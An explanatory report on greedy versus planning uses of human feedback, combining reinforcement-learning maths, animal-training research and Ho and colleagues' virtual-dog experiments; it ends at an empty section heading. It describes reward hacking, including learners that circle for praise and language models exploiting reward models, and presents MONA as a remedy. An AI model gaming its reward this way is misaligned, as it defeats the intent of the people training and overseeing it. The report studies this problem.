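# Myopic and Planning Uses of Human Feedback in Training Agents

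## What is the difference between following feedback and planning over it?

Human feedback is a signal by which a person evaluates an agent's behaviour. It may be praise, a treat, a key press, or a stated preference for one behaviour over another. The agent may be a dog, a robot or a computer program. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents improve by acting and receiving evaluations, traditionally relied on scoring rules that programmers wrote in advance. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also let people evaluate agents directly, and chatbot developers now use such judgments in training.

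An agent can use the same human feedback in different ways. A myopic, or greedy, agent chooses the action with the best expected immediate feedback and ignores later feedback. A planning agent treats feedback as reward and chooses actions for the total reward it expects over time. For a single, isolated decision, both make the same choice. Their choices can differ when an action affects the feedback available later. A planning agent may then find unintended ways to collect praise from its trainer, and a greedy agent may overlook actions that the trainer did not praise immediately.

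### States, rewards and values

Picture a dog on a path of three tiles, S1, S2 and S3, with a house beyond the last one. The dog's situation at any moment is its state, s, here the tile it stands on. What it can do there is an action, a: a step forward or a step back. Its policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Reward, written R(s, a), or r for short, is the number it receives for one step, and return is the sum of rewards over time, with later ones usually counted for less:

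G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward, r₀, counts, and Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such an objective fully myopic. At γ = 1 a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now. An agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99. How much time that covers depends on the length of a step. Knox and Stone mention an earlier system whose steps lasted five milliseconds, so even at γ = 0.99 a reward one second away kept only about 13 percent of its value.

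Two value functions measure expected return. The state value V is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows policy π. The action value Q is the return it can expect if it first takes action a, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π from then on. Advantage, A, is the difference between them: how much better or worse an action is than what the policy would achieve from the same state. With E for "the average outcome" and s′ for the next state:

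Vπ(s) = E[G, starting in s and following π]

Qπ(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γVπ(s′)]

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

Suppose the dog gets a reward of 1 for entering the house and no other rewards, and that γ is 0.9. If the dog always steps forward, V is 1 at S3, 0.9 at S2 and 0.81 at S1. Stepping back from S2 leads to S1, so its action value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and its advantage is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. Stepping forward from S2 has an advantage of 0 because the dog already does that.

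In these terms the greedy agent and the planning agent differ by one term, where V* stands for the value under the best available policy:

greedy: choose the a with the highest R(s, a)

planning: choose the a with the highest R(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)]

Dropping the second term makes learning much easier because, as Knox and Stone point out, the agent then only has to predict the person's next response, which is ordinary supervised learning (fitting a function to labelled examples). However, the feedback can then convey a policy but not a goal. A planning agent could find its own route from very sparse feedback, such as −1 for every step and 0 for the step that reaches the goal, and could find a new route if the old one were blocked. Under that scheme, every step short of the goal looks equally bad to a greedy agent, so its trainer has to evaluate each move, or, in Knox and Stone's word, "micromanage".

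### Three readings of "good dog"

So far, this report has treated feedback and reward as the same number. But a person who says "good dog" doesn't specify what kind of number the praise represents. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed three possibilities, each with its own formula for the feedback f.

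Under the reward interpretation, f(s, a) = R(s, a), so the agent should accumulate as much praise as possible. This is the interpretation under which it makes sense to plan over feedback.

On the verdict reading, f(s, a) = Aπ(s, a), so praise means that the dog has just done better than it usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed advantage as a model of how trainers respond, because the same step can deserve different feedback at different stages of training. A dog that goes forward half the time and back half the time at S2, but always goes forward everywhere else, has a state value at S2 of about 0.76. A forward step there has an action value of 0.9, and so an advantage of about +0.14. For the dog that always walks forward, the same step has an advantage of 0, so praise fades as the habit forms. The verdict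 also accounts for the future, because Q already includes the consequences of the action. As long as the agent keeps to its policy, its later advantages average zero, so adding them up would give it no further information.

On the sign reading, f(s, a) is 1 if a is the action the trainer has in mind for state s, and 0 otherwise. Praise is information about a target policy. In 2019 Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, modelled a learner of this kind as a detective of sorts, who works out the target from the feedback by Bayes' rule:

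P(target | history) ∝ P(target) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, target) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, target) × …

The learner starts with a belief about what the trainer might want, then shifts that belief towards the targets that would have made the observed praise and scolding likely. Hearing "good dog" ten times for the same step makes the learner more confident that the step is right, but doesn't make the step worth repeating for its own sake.

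Researchers also sort these readings by whether the feedback depends on the learner's current behavior. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) calls feedback policy-dependent if it depends on that behavior, as a verdict does, and policy-independent if it reflects only the quality of the chosen action. Ho and colleagues' experiments provide direct evidence about which reading people intend.

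### The learner's horizon and the judge's

Whether a greedy learner behaves short-sightedly depends on how the person giving feedback judges its actions. Suppose a flower bed lies between the dog and the house, so the right first step is sideways, away from the door. An owner who looks only at the distance to the door scolds the dog for that step, while one who thinks about the whole route praises it. With the second owner, the dog gets round the flowers even though it is just as greedy.

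Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this separation. Their learner maximises only the score of its current step, but the score has two parts:

choose the a with the highest r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is far-sighted approval, a judge's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The objective has no term for the learner's own future score. The judge must give approval before seeing what the action leads to, because scoring the action by its results would indirectly bring those results back into the learner's objective. One limitation is that the learner gets no encouragement for a good plan if the judge cannot see its merit.

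The designer chooses what counts as one step, and this choice determines what "greedy" means in practice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods for training language models, the systems behind chatbots, treat each prompt as independent and the whole response as a single action. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit, meaning a choice that is made in a context but doesn't affect the next choice. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise describes giving a full response one score, typically with no next state and usually no discounting. A model trained this way may write a well-organised ten-paragraph answer, but its training gives it no credit for what the user says two messages later.

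### A dog that never goes in

The reverse combination, a far-sighted learner with a judge who scores one step at a time, causes problems. Ho and colleagues give the example of Fido, a dog whose owner gives him a biscuit each time he moves along the path towards the house. If Fido treats each biscuit as a sign that he is going the right way, he learns the route. If he wants as many biscuits as possible, he does better to go back and forth along the path and never enter the house.

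We can work this out exactly with just three tiles. Each step forward earns +1, including the step into the house, and each step back earns −0.5. Entering the house ends the episode, so no more reward follows.

The greedy dog compares +1 with −0.5 on every tile where it has a choice, and goes straight in. The planning dog behaves the same way until it reaches S3. There, entering is worth 1. Stepping back to S2, forward to S3, and so on forever is worth

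C = −0.5 + γ(1) + γ²(−0.5) + γ³(1) + …

Each round trip takes two steps and contributes −0.5 + γ, measured from its own start. The next round trip contributes the same amount multiplied by γ², the one after that by γ⁴. Taking out the common factor and summing the series gives

C = (γ − 0.5)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

The dog prefers circling when C is greater than 1. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ² turns that condition into γ − 0.5 > 1 − γ², or γ² + γ − 1.5 > 0. The positive root is (−1 + √7)/2, so the dog circles once γ exceeds about 0.82.

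| γ | Entering the house | Circling forever | The dog's choice at S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | enters |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | enters |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 | enters |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.4/0.19 ≈ 2.1 | circles |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.49/0.0199 ≈ 24.6 | circles |

If the first lap is worth taking, the dog keeps circling and never goes in. One lap followed by entering is worth −0.5 + γ + γ², which exceeds 1 under exactly the same condition as circling forever does. After each lap the dog is back at S3 with the same choice, so it takes another lap.

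A loop of this sort is a positive reward cycle, or positive circuit: behaviour that returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward. In Ho and colleagues' formula, where F is the feedback for moving from one state to the next and the last move leads back to s₀, the cycle is positive if

F(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + γⁿF(sₙ, aₙ, s₀) > 0

Starting from S3, the cycle's sum is γ − 0.5, which is positive for any γ above 0.5. When γ is between 0.5 and 0.82, the dog could gain from the cycle but gets more by going home.

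Ho and colleagues say the owner can break the cycle by rewarding the intermediate steps less or punishing the backward ones more. With a penalty of −1 for stepping back, a lap would bring a net gain only if γ + γ² were greater than 2, which is impossible. Praising only the final step also works on the planning dog, provided that backward steps are still punished. If the owner stops scolding as well, a greedy dog at S2 no longer has a reason to prefer forward to back. A time limit does not reliably help. With five steps available and no discounting, a dog that makes one detour before entering gets a total reward of 3.5, compared with 3 for walking directly.

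Much of this happens because entering the house ends the praise. The task is episodic, meaning that it stops at a goal and the agent's earlier choices do not affect the next episode. A continuing task has no such break. Suppose the owner carries the dog from the house back to S1 each time, and the dog counts the praise from the next walk as a consequence of having gone in. Walking forward now earns +1 at every step forever, for a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. No other behaviour can match that, so even a very patient dog goes straight in. Knox and Stone made the same change to tasks that people taught to simulated agents, and tested how it affected learning.

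Reading feedback only for its sign does not protect an agent that then adds up the signs. Shah and colleagues proved that a reward-maximising learner reaches the trainer's intended policy if it gets 1 for each correct action and 0 for each wrong one, but their proof sums these rewards over an endless run of steps. If the episode ends when the dog reaches the house, circling earns γ/(1 − γ²), and the dog starts to prefer it at a γ of only about 0.62. Removing the scolding makes circling more attractive, because wrong steps no longer reduce the total.

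### Exploitation and drift

Knox and Stone distinguish the learning objective, which the agent optimises, from the task objective, which the trainer has in mind and by which the result will be judged. The circling dog has learned to satisfy the learning objective perfectly, but it scores nothing on the task objective.

Exploitation, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that earns high feedback without doing what the trainer wants. Farquhar and colleagues divide it by the number of steps it needs. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward. If an owner gives a barking dog a biscuit to quiet it, a greedy dog will bark. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps together to get a high return. The dog's retreat from S3 fits this description, since it loses 0.5 by itself and is worthwhile only because of the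 step that follows. Greedy use of feedback removes the incentive to retreat but not the incentive to bark.

Drift is a gradual movement away from what was intended, and it can happen to the agent or to the person training it. Liu and colleagues use the word for drift in the agent. A language model is often trained with a reward model, a learned function that predicts the feedback a person would give. Under continued optimisation, the language model's policy can drift far from where it started and exploit the predictor's weaknesses, so developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. The person's judgments can drift as well. Knox and Stone suspect that a trainer's inner standard changes during a session, so they recommend that a learner give recent feedback more weight. A person's standard can drift even if the agent does no planning, as when an owner slowly comes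 to accept a dog that stops at the doorstep.

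## How do animal trainers use reinforcement?

Animal trainers can send animals only simple signals, yet they have taught them to guide blind people, find mines at sea and detect explosives. MacGlashan and colleagues call this an "existence proof" that people can teach complex behaviour with such signals. Trainers' main tool is reinforcement, which in psychology means any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to happen again. Food is a primary reinforcer because animals want it without training.

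### Teaching a dog to touch a cupboard handle

In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described the method for readers who wanted to try it at home. One exercise is to get a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose, without coaxing it, talking to it or touching it.

The dog first has to learn that a sound means food. The trainer clicks a "cricket", a small noisemaker, tosses the dog a piece of food, waits half a minute and repeats. The pieces are so small that thirty or forty of them hardly reduce the dog's hunger. Skinner warns the trainer not to reach for the food before clicking. The sound is ready for use when the dog hears it and immediately turns and goes to where the food lands.

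At first the trainer clicks and gives the dog food for any movement. Once the dog is moving about, the trainer clicks only when it turns towards the cupboard, then only when it gets nearer, then only when its nose approaches the handle. After its nose first touches the handle, the dog gets food only for touching it. Skinner thought even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes to teach this.

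Psychologists call this shaping, or successive approximation. The trainer first reinforces behaviour that slightly resembles the goal, then raises the criterion so that only a closer resemblance earns food. If the trainer raises it too fast, the dog may go without food for so long that it stops facing the cupboard, and the trainer has to go back a stage.

The psychologist Gail Peterson writes in *The World's First Look at Shaping* that Skinner had probably never trained a dog this way before publishing the instructions. A writer from *Look* magazine decided to test them. He brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to train her to "run up the wall". Skinner used the flash of the photographer's camera instead of a click, taped horizontal stripes to the wall, and rewarded Agnes for reaching higher and higher stripes. She was running up the wall within twenty minutes. Peterson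 thinks luck helped, because Dalmatians like to jump and the stripes probably gave Agnes something to aim at.

A rising criterion also prevents the problem with Fido, the dog in the previous section who could collect biscuits by going back and forth on a path because his owner rewarded every forward step. Once the trainer has moved on to the next stage, Skinner's dog gets no food for repeating its turn towards the cupboard. But a dog that planned far enough ahead could exploit the advice to go back a stage by refusing to cooperate until the trainer lowered the criterion, then collecting food for easier work. Skinner does not discuss this possibility, and the method seems to rely on dogs not thinking that way.

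### Longer sequences and fewer treats

Trainers can also build a chain, a sequence of actions with food only at the end. In Skinner's example, the trainer shapes a pigeon to press one key on a toy piano. The trainer then gives food only when the bird has played two notes in the right order, and briefly turns off the light after any other combination. The trainer adds more notes in the same way. Skinner reports that pigeons, chickens, small dogs and cats have learned tunes of four or five notes.

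In a more elaborate chain, a pigeon seems to name the suit of a playing card. When the bird pecks the card, the trainer uncovers four labels, and the bird has to peck the correct one. In the finished routine, pecking the card earns no food and only gives the bird access to the labels, where it can earn some.

Once a behaviour is reliable, the trainer can fade the reward by feeding the animal for only some of its correct responses. On a fixed-ratio schedule, for example, the animal might get food for every fifth response. Skinner compares such schedules to wages, piecework and gambling machines, and writes that they can keep an animal working at full strength for many hours.

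However, the trainer cannot phase out the food entirely, because the dog would eventually stop the behaviour. When Skinner wants the dog to stop touching the handle before its next lesson, the trainer stops feeding it for touches until it no longer makes them, a process called extinction. The dog changes because the food has stopped, but a learner that treats feedback as a judgement of its current behaviour would take zero feedback to mean "no better or worse than usual" and have no reason to change.

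### What does the click add?

Many trainers now use a clicker, a hand-held device that developed from the toy cricket. Karen Pryor, a dolphin trainer who turned to dogs, popularised the technique with her book *Don't Shoot the Dog!* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2016, *How clicker training works*). Dolphin trainers use a whistle for the same purpose. Grisha Stewart's *What is Clicker Training?* describes how they first whistle when a dolphin puts its nose out of the water and gradually work up to a high jump. The click or whistle marks one moment in the animal's behaviour, and the trainer can give the food afterwards.

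Feng and colleagues compare three explanations of how this works:

- On the reinforcing hypothesis, the click takes on some of the value of the food and becomes rewarding itself.
- On the marking hypothesis, a noticeable sound draws attention to what the animal was just doing. It should help even if the animal has never heard it together with food.
- On the bridging hypothesis, the signal fills the gap between the action and the food, so it should help more when it covers more of the gap.

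Laboratory experiments strongly support the first explanation, that clicks work as reinforcers. In one of Skinner's experiments, four rats heard a sound paired with food sixty times, then got a lever that produced the sound but no food. They pressed it often at first, but had almost stopped within thirty to fifty trials. In a later experiment, horses also worked for a food-related signal for half an hour, but in a second half-hour they did no better than horses that heard a neutral signal. A click can therefore teach a new action without food, but it loses its effect unless food keeps following it. Feng and colleagues conclude that clicks probably work as reinforcers, and may also mark and bridge.

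It is less clear that clicks speed up ordinary training. Feng and colleagues found five studies that compared a signal plus food with food alone, and the animals learned faster with the signal in only one of them, on dwarf goats. The animals may have had too little preparation. The studies that reported the number of pairings of signal and food used just twenty, while Skinner used between 50 and 200. But in a later study, *Clicker training does not enhance learning in mixed-breed shelter puppies (Canis familiaris)*, Dorey, Blandina and Udell (2020) also found no evidence that a click or a spoken cue improved on food alone. Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, in *The click is not the trick*, describe the evidence for the clicker's superiority in dogs as largely anecdotal. If the trainer can deliver food immediately, the click may add little.

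### The cost of a late reward

A click is more useful when food has to come late. Skinner wrote that "a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect" of a reinforcer. In a 1948 experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, rats learned to tell black from white in a median of 20 trials when the reward came at once, but needed 580 when it came five seconds late. When an immediate signal preceded the late reward, the median fell to 155, still almost eight times as many as with no delay.

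In *The Effects of Delayed Positive Reinforcement on Learning in Dogs*, Browne (2015) tested much shorter delays on 60 pet dogs. Each dog was alone in a pen with two food-scented boxes. Putting its nose into the yellow box set off a beep and released a piece of food, and the blue box did nothing. Browne sat behind a screen so the dogs could not pick up hints.

| Timing | Dogs that learned | Average time to learn |
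|---|---|---|
| Beep and food at once | 12 of 20 | 9 min 18 s |
| Beep and food after 1 second | 5 of 20 | 24 min 38 s |
| Beep at once, food after 1 second | 8 of 20 | 29 min 52 s |

The numbers of successful dogs fit Skinner's warning, but they are not conclusive. The difference between the three groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.079), and Browne assigned dogs to groups according to how the equipment was set up, not at random. The early beep may have helped a few more dogs to learn, but it did not make the successful ones learn faster. Of the 27 dogs that failed with late food, 13 learned after Browne switched them to immediate food, though by then they had also had more practice.

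Lord (2011), in *Dog Behaviour*, got a similar result with shaping. Lord rewarded dogs first for looking at a weighted wand, then for approaching it, then for touching it anywhere, and finally for touching its top with their noses. Across three studies, a two-second delay in reinforcement slowed learning and sometimes prevented it.

Ordinary owners are often late by about this much. At dog training clubs, Browne found that praise came 0.62 seconds after the dog's response on average, and food after 0.98 seconds. Dogs still learn at these clubs, and one likely reason is that their owners' movements signal that feedback is coming. In further observations, owners moved before giving any deliberate feedback in about three quarters of trials, after 0.31 seconds on average. A moving hand could work as an accidental click, which would also explain why Skinner told trainers not to reach for the food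 first.

### How far ahead do animals look?

Discounting alone does not explain the failures in Browne's experiment, so these figures should not be read as a discount factor or as evidence that a dog cares about nothing more than a second away. If a dog valued food one second from now at half as much as food now, the yellow box would be worth half a treat and the blue box nothing, so the dog should still choose yellow.

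A better explanation is that the dog does not know which action earned the food. As *Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD* explains, a reinforcer strengthens whatever state the animal is in when the reinforcer arrives. The longer the delay, the more likely the animal is to have moved on, so that the reinforcer strengthens something else. Browne noticed that one second was long enough for a dog to take its head out of the box. This problem of assigning credit would affect even an animal that cared a great deal about the future.

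Research on the brain also suggests that coping with delay is a separate ability. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* reports that rats with damage to part of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, learned to press a lever normally when food came immediately but did worse than healthy rats when it was delayed.

The length of the window also varies. Browne cites experiments in which rats learned to press a lever with reinforcement delays of up to 32 seconds, and pigeons learned to peck a key with delays of up to 30 seconds. These animals had more practice and were hungrier than Browne's dogs. In one such study, they were at 70 percent of their normal weight and had twenty sessions. Most of the dogs had one or two sessions per condition and had gone without food for about six hours. People can learn across much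 longer delays by putting the connection between action and reward into words, as when a child remembers that doing homework earned a smile.

Choices between rewards are better evidence about discounting than the delay experiments are. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes research in which animals strongly preferred a sooner reward even when waiting would have brought them more food overall. This preference does look short-sighted, but the animals were choosing between rewards they already knew, whereas the delay experiments test whether an animal can discover the connection between its action and the reward at all.

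A pigeon that plays a chain of four notes for one piece of grain might anticipate the grain and choose its notes accordingly. Or each note might have become a signal that food is closer, so that the bird only has to pursue the next signal. In the second case, the signals act like the value function V in the previous section, carrying the value of a later reward back to the present action. The two birds would look the same to an observer, so a long chain does not prove that an animal plans.

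### Food is also pay

Trainers use food to tell an animal which action they want, but the animal also wants the food. Skinner notes that a dog trained to touch a handle will keep touching it as long as it is hungry. If the food were only information, the dog's hunger would not matter once it had learned what to do.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a student named Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. Allen keeps writing this way after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work, because he took the praise as information about good writing. A learner that only wanted praise would have no reason to continue. Ho and colleagues argue that this use of feedback is especially developed in humans, which would explain why people reward and punish one another so much more than other animals do.

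Extinction suggests that trained animals are closer to the second kind of learner, but it does not prove this, because a dog could also take the missing food as a sign that the trainer now wants something else. If animals do work for the food itself, the trainer has to make sure that the easiest way to get it is always the next step towards the goal.

Skinner warns that once a dog has learned that the click means food, it will probably start begging, even before the first lesson, by staring at the trainer or jumping up. The dog has learned that food comes from a person and is trying to influence that person. The trainer can remedy this by never clicking while the dog is close or facing the trainer.

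Skinner also describes a learner who gradually retrains the teacher. A busy mother ignores her child's quiet requests and answers only when the child raises its voice, so the child gets louder. She gets used to the new level and starts to answer only still louder calls. Skinner presents this as a familiar family problem, not an experiment, but it shows how exploitation and drift could arise without planning. The child only has to repeat whatever got attention last time, and the calls get louder because the mother raises her standard, as a trainer raises a criterion. Skinner advises her to answer most acceptable requests and never to reward the annoying ones.

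### When instinct takes over

Animals can also drift away from a trained behaviour even when they gain nothing by drifting. Keller Breland was one of the students who helped Skinner shape a pigeon by hand for the first time, in 1943. He and his wife, Marian, later went into business training animals for shows, advertisements and displays. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) covers fourteen years of their work with 38 species and more than 6,000 animals, and describes some of their failures.

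One pig had to carry wooden coins to a large piggy bank, usually four or five for each portion of food. At first it worked quickly. Over several weeks it began to drop the coins, push them about with its snout and toss them in the air, until it needed about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet. It no longer earned enough to eat in a day, and making it hungrier did not help. The same thing happened with pig after pig. A raccoon with a similar task rubbed its two coins together and dipped them into the box without letting go. At least a fifth of the chickens that had to peck toy capsules off a slide began to drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor.

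Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift, meaning that "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior." Pigs root for food, raccoons rub and wash it, and chickens break open seed pods. These cases do not fit either use of feedback described in the previous section. A greedy pig and a planning pig would both put the coin in the bank, because that was the quickest way to the food and nothing in the task required a delay. The pig was not exploiting its trainers either, since it was going hungry. The Brelands concluded that trainers cannot predict or control an animal's behaviour without knowing its instincts and evolutionary history. Some colleagues took this as a betrayal of their field. Marian Breland Bailey recalled that Skinner did too at first, but they later made up, in an interview reproduced in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*.

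### Clicker training for machines

Engineers began to copy these methods in the 1990s. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that started with "innate" behaviours, which were sequences of actions and the conditions that allowed them. Shaping then changed these sequences, and the robot learned several tasks from the same innate behaviour. *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters* presents Sydney K9.0, a project that produced a virtual character people could teach by clicker training.

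In 2002 Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues adapted clicker training to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot pet, so that owners could teach it unusual actions and sequences of actions. They judged the method promising. *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (2002) combined ideas from animal training with reinforcement learning so that virtual characters could learn in real time.

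These machines did not need food, so their designers had to decide what value to give a click and how the machine should respond to it. Designers using reinforcement learning commonly treated the trainer's signals as reward and had the machine collect as much of it as possible. In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues call the results of such attempts "spectacularly disappointing". The machines often unlearned what they had been taught, or picked up unintended habits that their trainers failed to notice.

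## What do people mean when they reward or punish a learner?

Ho and colleagues tested whether people who give feedback intend it as reward for the learner to collect. In experiments published in 2019, they asked people to teach a virtual dog or child, and recorded which moves the teachers rewarded, which they punished, and how they responded when the learner exploited them.

### Reinforcement or communication

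Suppose a two-year-old called Alex uses the toilet for the first time and his parents give him candy. Alex might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be the right thing to do because his parents rewarded it. Ho and colleagues wanted to know which conclusion teachers expect a learner to draw. Teachers may use feedback as reinforcement, to set up incentives, or as communication, to tell the learner what they want.

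Each hypothesis has a matching model of the learner. The reward-maximising learner is the planning agent described earlier, which chooses actions to maximise expected total discounted feedback.

The action-signalling learner instead works out the teacher's target policy by Bayes' rule, using the formula given earlier for a learner that acts like a detective. To do this, it needs an assumption about how teachers respond to right and wrong actions. Feedback f runs from −1 to 1, and the model assumes

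P(f | the action was right) = 1/(1 + e^(−βf))

P(f | the action was wrong) = 1/(1 + e^(βf))

where β sets how consistent the learner expects the teacher to be. Dividing the first line by the second shows that each piece of feedback multiplies the odds that the action was right by e^(βf). Suppose the learner has two possible moves, thinks them equally likely to be right, and uses β = 2, the value in the experiments. One biscuit (f = 1) raises the probability that the rewarded move is right from 50 to about 88 percent, and milder praise (f = 0.5) raises it to about 73 percent. Silence (f = 0) changes nothing. In each state, the learner takes the action that is most likely to be right.

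### How a loop in the feedback separates the hypotheses

Ho, Littman and colleagues pointed out in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) that the two models can make different predictions only if the reward maximiser gives enough weight to future feedback. They therefore needed a task with several steps, in which a teacher could create a positive reward cycle, to tell the hypotheses apart.

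Ho and colleagues proved that a fixed pattern of feedback cannot teach the target behaviour to a reward maximiser if repeating some loop of actions earns more reward than the target behaviour. A teacher who expects a reward maximiser should therefore avoid creating such loops, or remove them once the learner starts repeating them, but a teacher who uses feedback to send messages does not have this reason to avoid them.

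Finding a loop doesn't establish what the teacher meant, because the teacher may have overlooked it. Even people who understand reinforcement learning often create loops by mistake. The later experiments are important because they gave teachers a chance to see the problem and correct it.

### Twenty-four dogs, one move each

The task takes place on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The teacher wants the dog to go up twice, then right twice.

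In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited online watched 24 dogs make one move each, covering every possible move on the grid. After each move, they set a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Because each dog moved only once, nobody was reacting to a dog's earlier moves.

Whether a loop is worthwhile depends on how much a dog minds a scolding, so Ho and colleagues asked the participants. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. The researchers combined these answers with the feedback each person had given to check whether five possible loops were worthwhile, so they didn't have to assume a discount factor or decide for themselves how much praise is worth.

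Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one loop that, by their own judgment, a dog would want to repeat. One of the five loops goes up, up and right, then down through the garden and back to the start. Its six steps earned an average total of +1.20. Participants being generous in general does not explain this, because the average feedback across all 24 moves was close to zero.

Shocks and biscuits matter to a dog in themselves, whereas scolding and praise are more obviously messages. Experiment 1b therefore compared two groups of 40 people, one using a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and the other using only scolding and praise. In the first group 36 people created a loop, and in the second 35 did, so people seem to use even biscuits as messages.

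### Praise for staying on the path

Many participants did not follow the action-signalling model closely. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants by the similarity of their feedback. One group of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another group of 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, a pattern the researchers call state training. The other eight formed smaller groups. The group sizes depend somewhat on the method, since the 2015 analysis used another measure of similarity and put 17 people in each of the two main groups. In that analysis, Ho and colleagues found only one participant whose feedback would have suited a reward maximiser.

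State training creates an even simpler loop, because the dog gets a reward for every step as it walks back and forth. Few of these teachers had misunderstood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned getting the dog to the house when they described its goal in their own words. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later. Or they may have assumed that the dog already saw path and garden as two kinds of place, and tried to tell it which was allowed.

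If people using this strategy praise both directions equally strongly, neither a greedy learner nor an action-signalling one can tell from the praise which way to go. Experiment 1a is therefore stronger evidence against reinforcement than for the particular kind of communication in the model.

### A dog that keeps improving

A teacher might praise every step at first and stop once the dog has learned the route, as animal trainers do when they phase out food rewards. The early loops would then do no lasting harm. Experiments 2a and 2b tested this by having participants train a single dog over several "game days". The dog's moves followed a script, so it improved whatever the participants did, but in Experiment 2a they all believed it was responding to them at least a little. After some days of perfect behaviour, the dog walked the six-step loop.

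| | Experiment 2a | Experiment 2b |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 41 |
| Perfect days before the loop | 2 | 7 |
| Reward for intermediate steps on the day of the loop | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Average total for the loop | +0.67 | +0.19 |
| 95% confidence interval for the total | 0.31 to 1.06 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

In both experiments, rewards for the intermediate steps shrank day by day but stayed well above zero. Participants' ratings of the dog's ability closely matched its real accuracy, so they had noticed its progress. But after seven perfect days, the total reward for the loop was no longer reliably positive.

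Ho and colleagues take both results as evidence for communication. They argue that a teacher who wanted to remove the loops could have cut the intermediate rewards quickly, and that other loops may have remained in Experiment 2b. But the decline in rewards is a problem for a simple version of their model, in which a correct step remains correct however often the dog takes it. The decline fits better with MacGlashan and colleagues' proposal that feedback depends on what the learner already does. Experiment 2b also does not show whether the rewards would have reached zero with more practice.

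### Learners that exploit their teachers

The learners in Experiment 3 actually responded to feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people each and assigned each person to one of six learning algorithms. Training lasted ten game days, and each day ended after ten steps or when the learner reached the goal.

Four of the algorithms maximised reward. Two of these were model-free, meaning they learned by trial and error which moves led to reward. The other two were model-based, meaning they had the layout of the grid and could plan a route as soon as they learned where the rewards were. One algorithm of each type started out neutral, and the other started out optimistic, with high expected rewards for untried moves. The last two algorithms were action-signalling learners with different starting assumptions. One treated all 2,592 possible target policies as equally likely, while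 the other allowed only 398 policies that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral.

The researchers first tested simulated teachers. A teacher that rewarded the dog only for reaching the house, and punished it for entering the garden or walking backwards, taught all six algorithms the full task. A teacher that rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners. So the reward maximisers could learn the task in the time available if the teacher gave them the right incentives.

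The human teachers got all six kinds of learner to stay on the path. They could also teach the action-signalling learners to go into the house, but largely failed with the reward maximisers, which stayed outside and collected praise. The better an algorithm was at finding reward, the worse it tended to learn what its teacher wanted. In the first version, model-based planners were harder to train than model-free learners, and optimistic learners were harder to train than neutral ones.

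Teachers did not cut the rewards that the learner was exploiting. In the first version, they gave reward maximisers about as much for intermediate steps as they gave action-signalling learners, and they gave model-based planners slightly more than model-free ones. Learners in this version made random moves 20 percent of the time, which could have hidden what they had learned. The second version removed the random moves, but teachers still did not cut the rewards. The third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet, and the main results were the same.

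This persistence is the best evidence that people do not have a far-sighted reward maximiser in mind. But they may have seen the dog circling without working out why, so it doesn't show that they understood the problem and chose to keep sending messages. The implication for designers is much the same either way, since ordinary users are unlikely to repair the incentives for a planning agent. But all these learners were virtual, and the teachers gave up nothing by handing out treats. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create similar loops and whether real children learn to exploit them.

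### Learning from people and learning from the world

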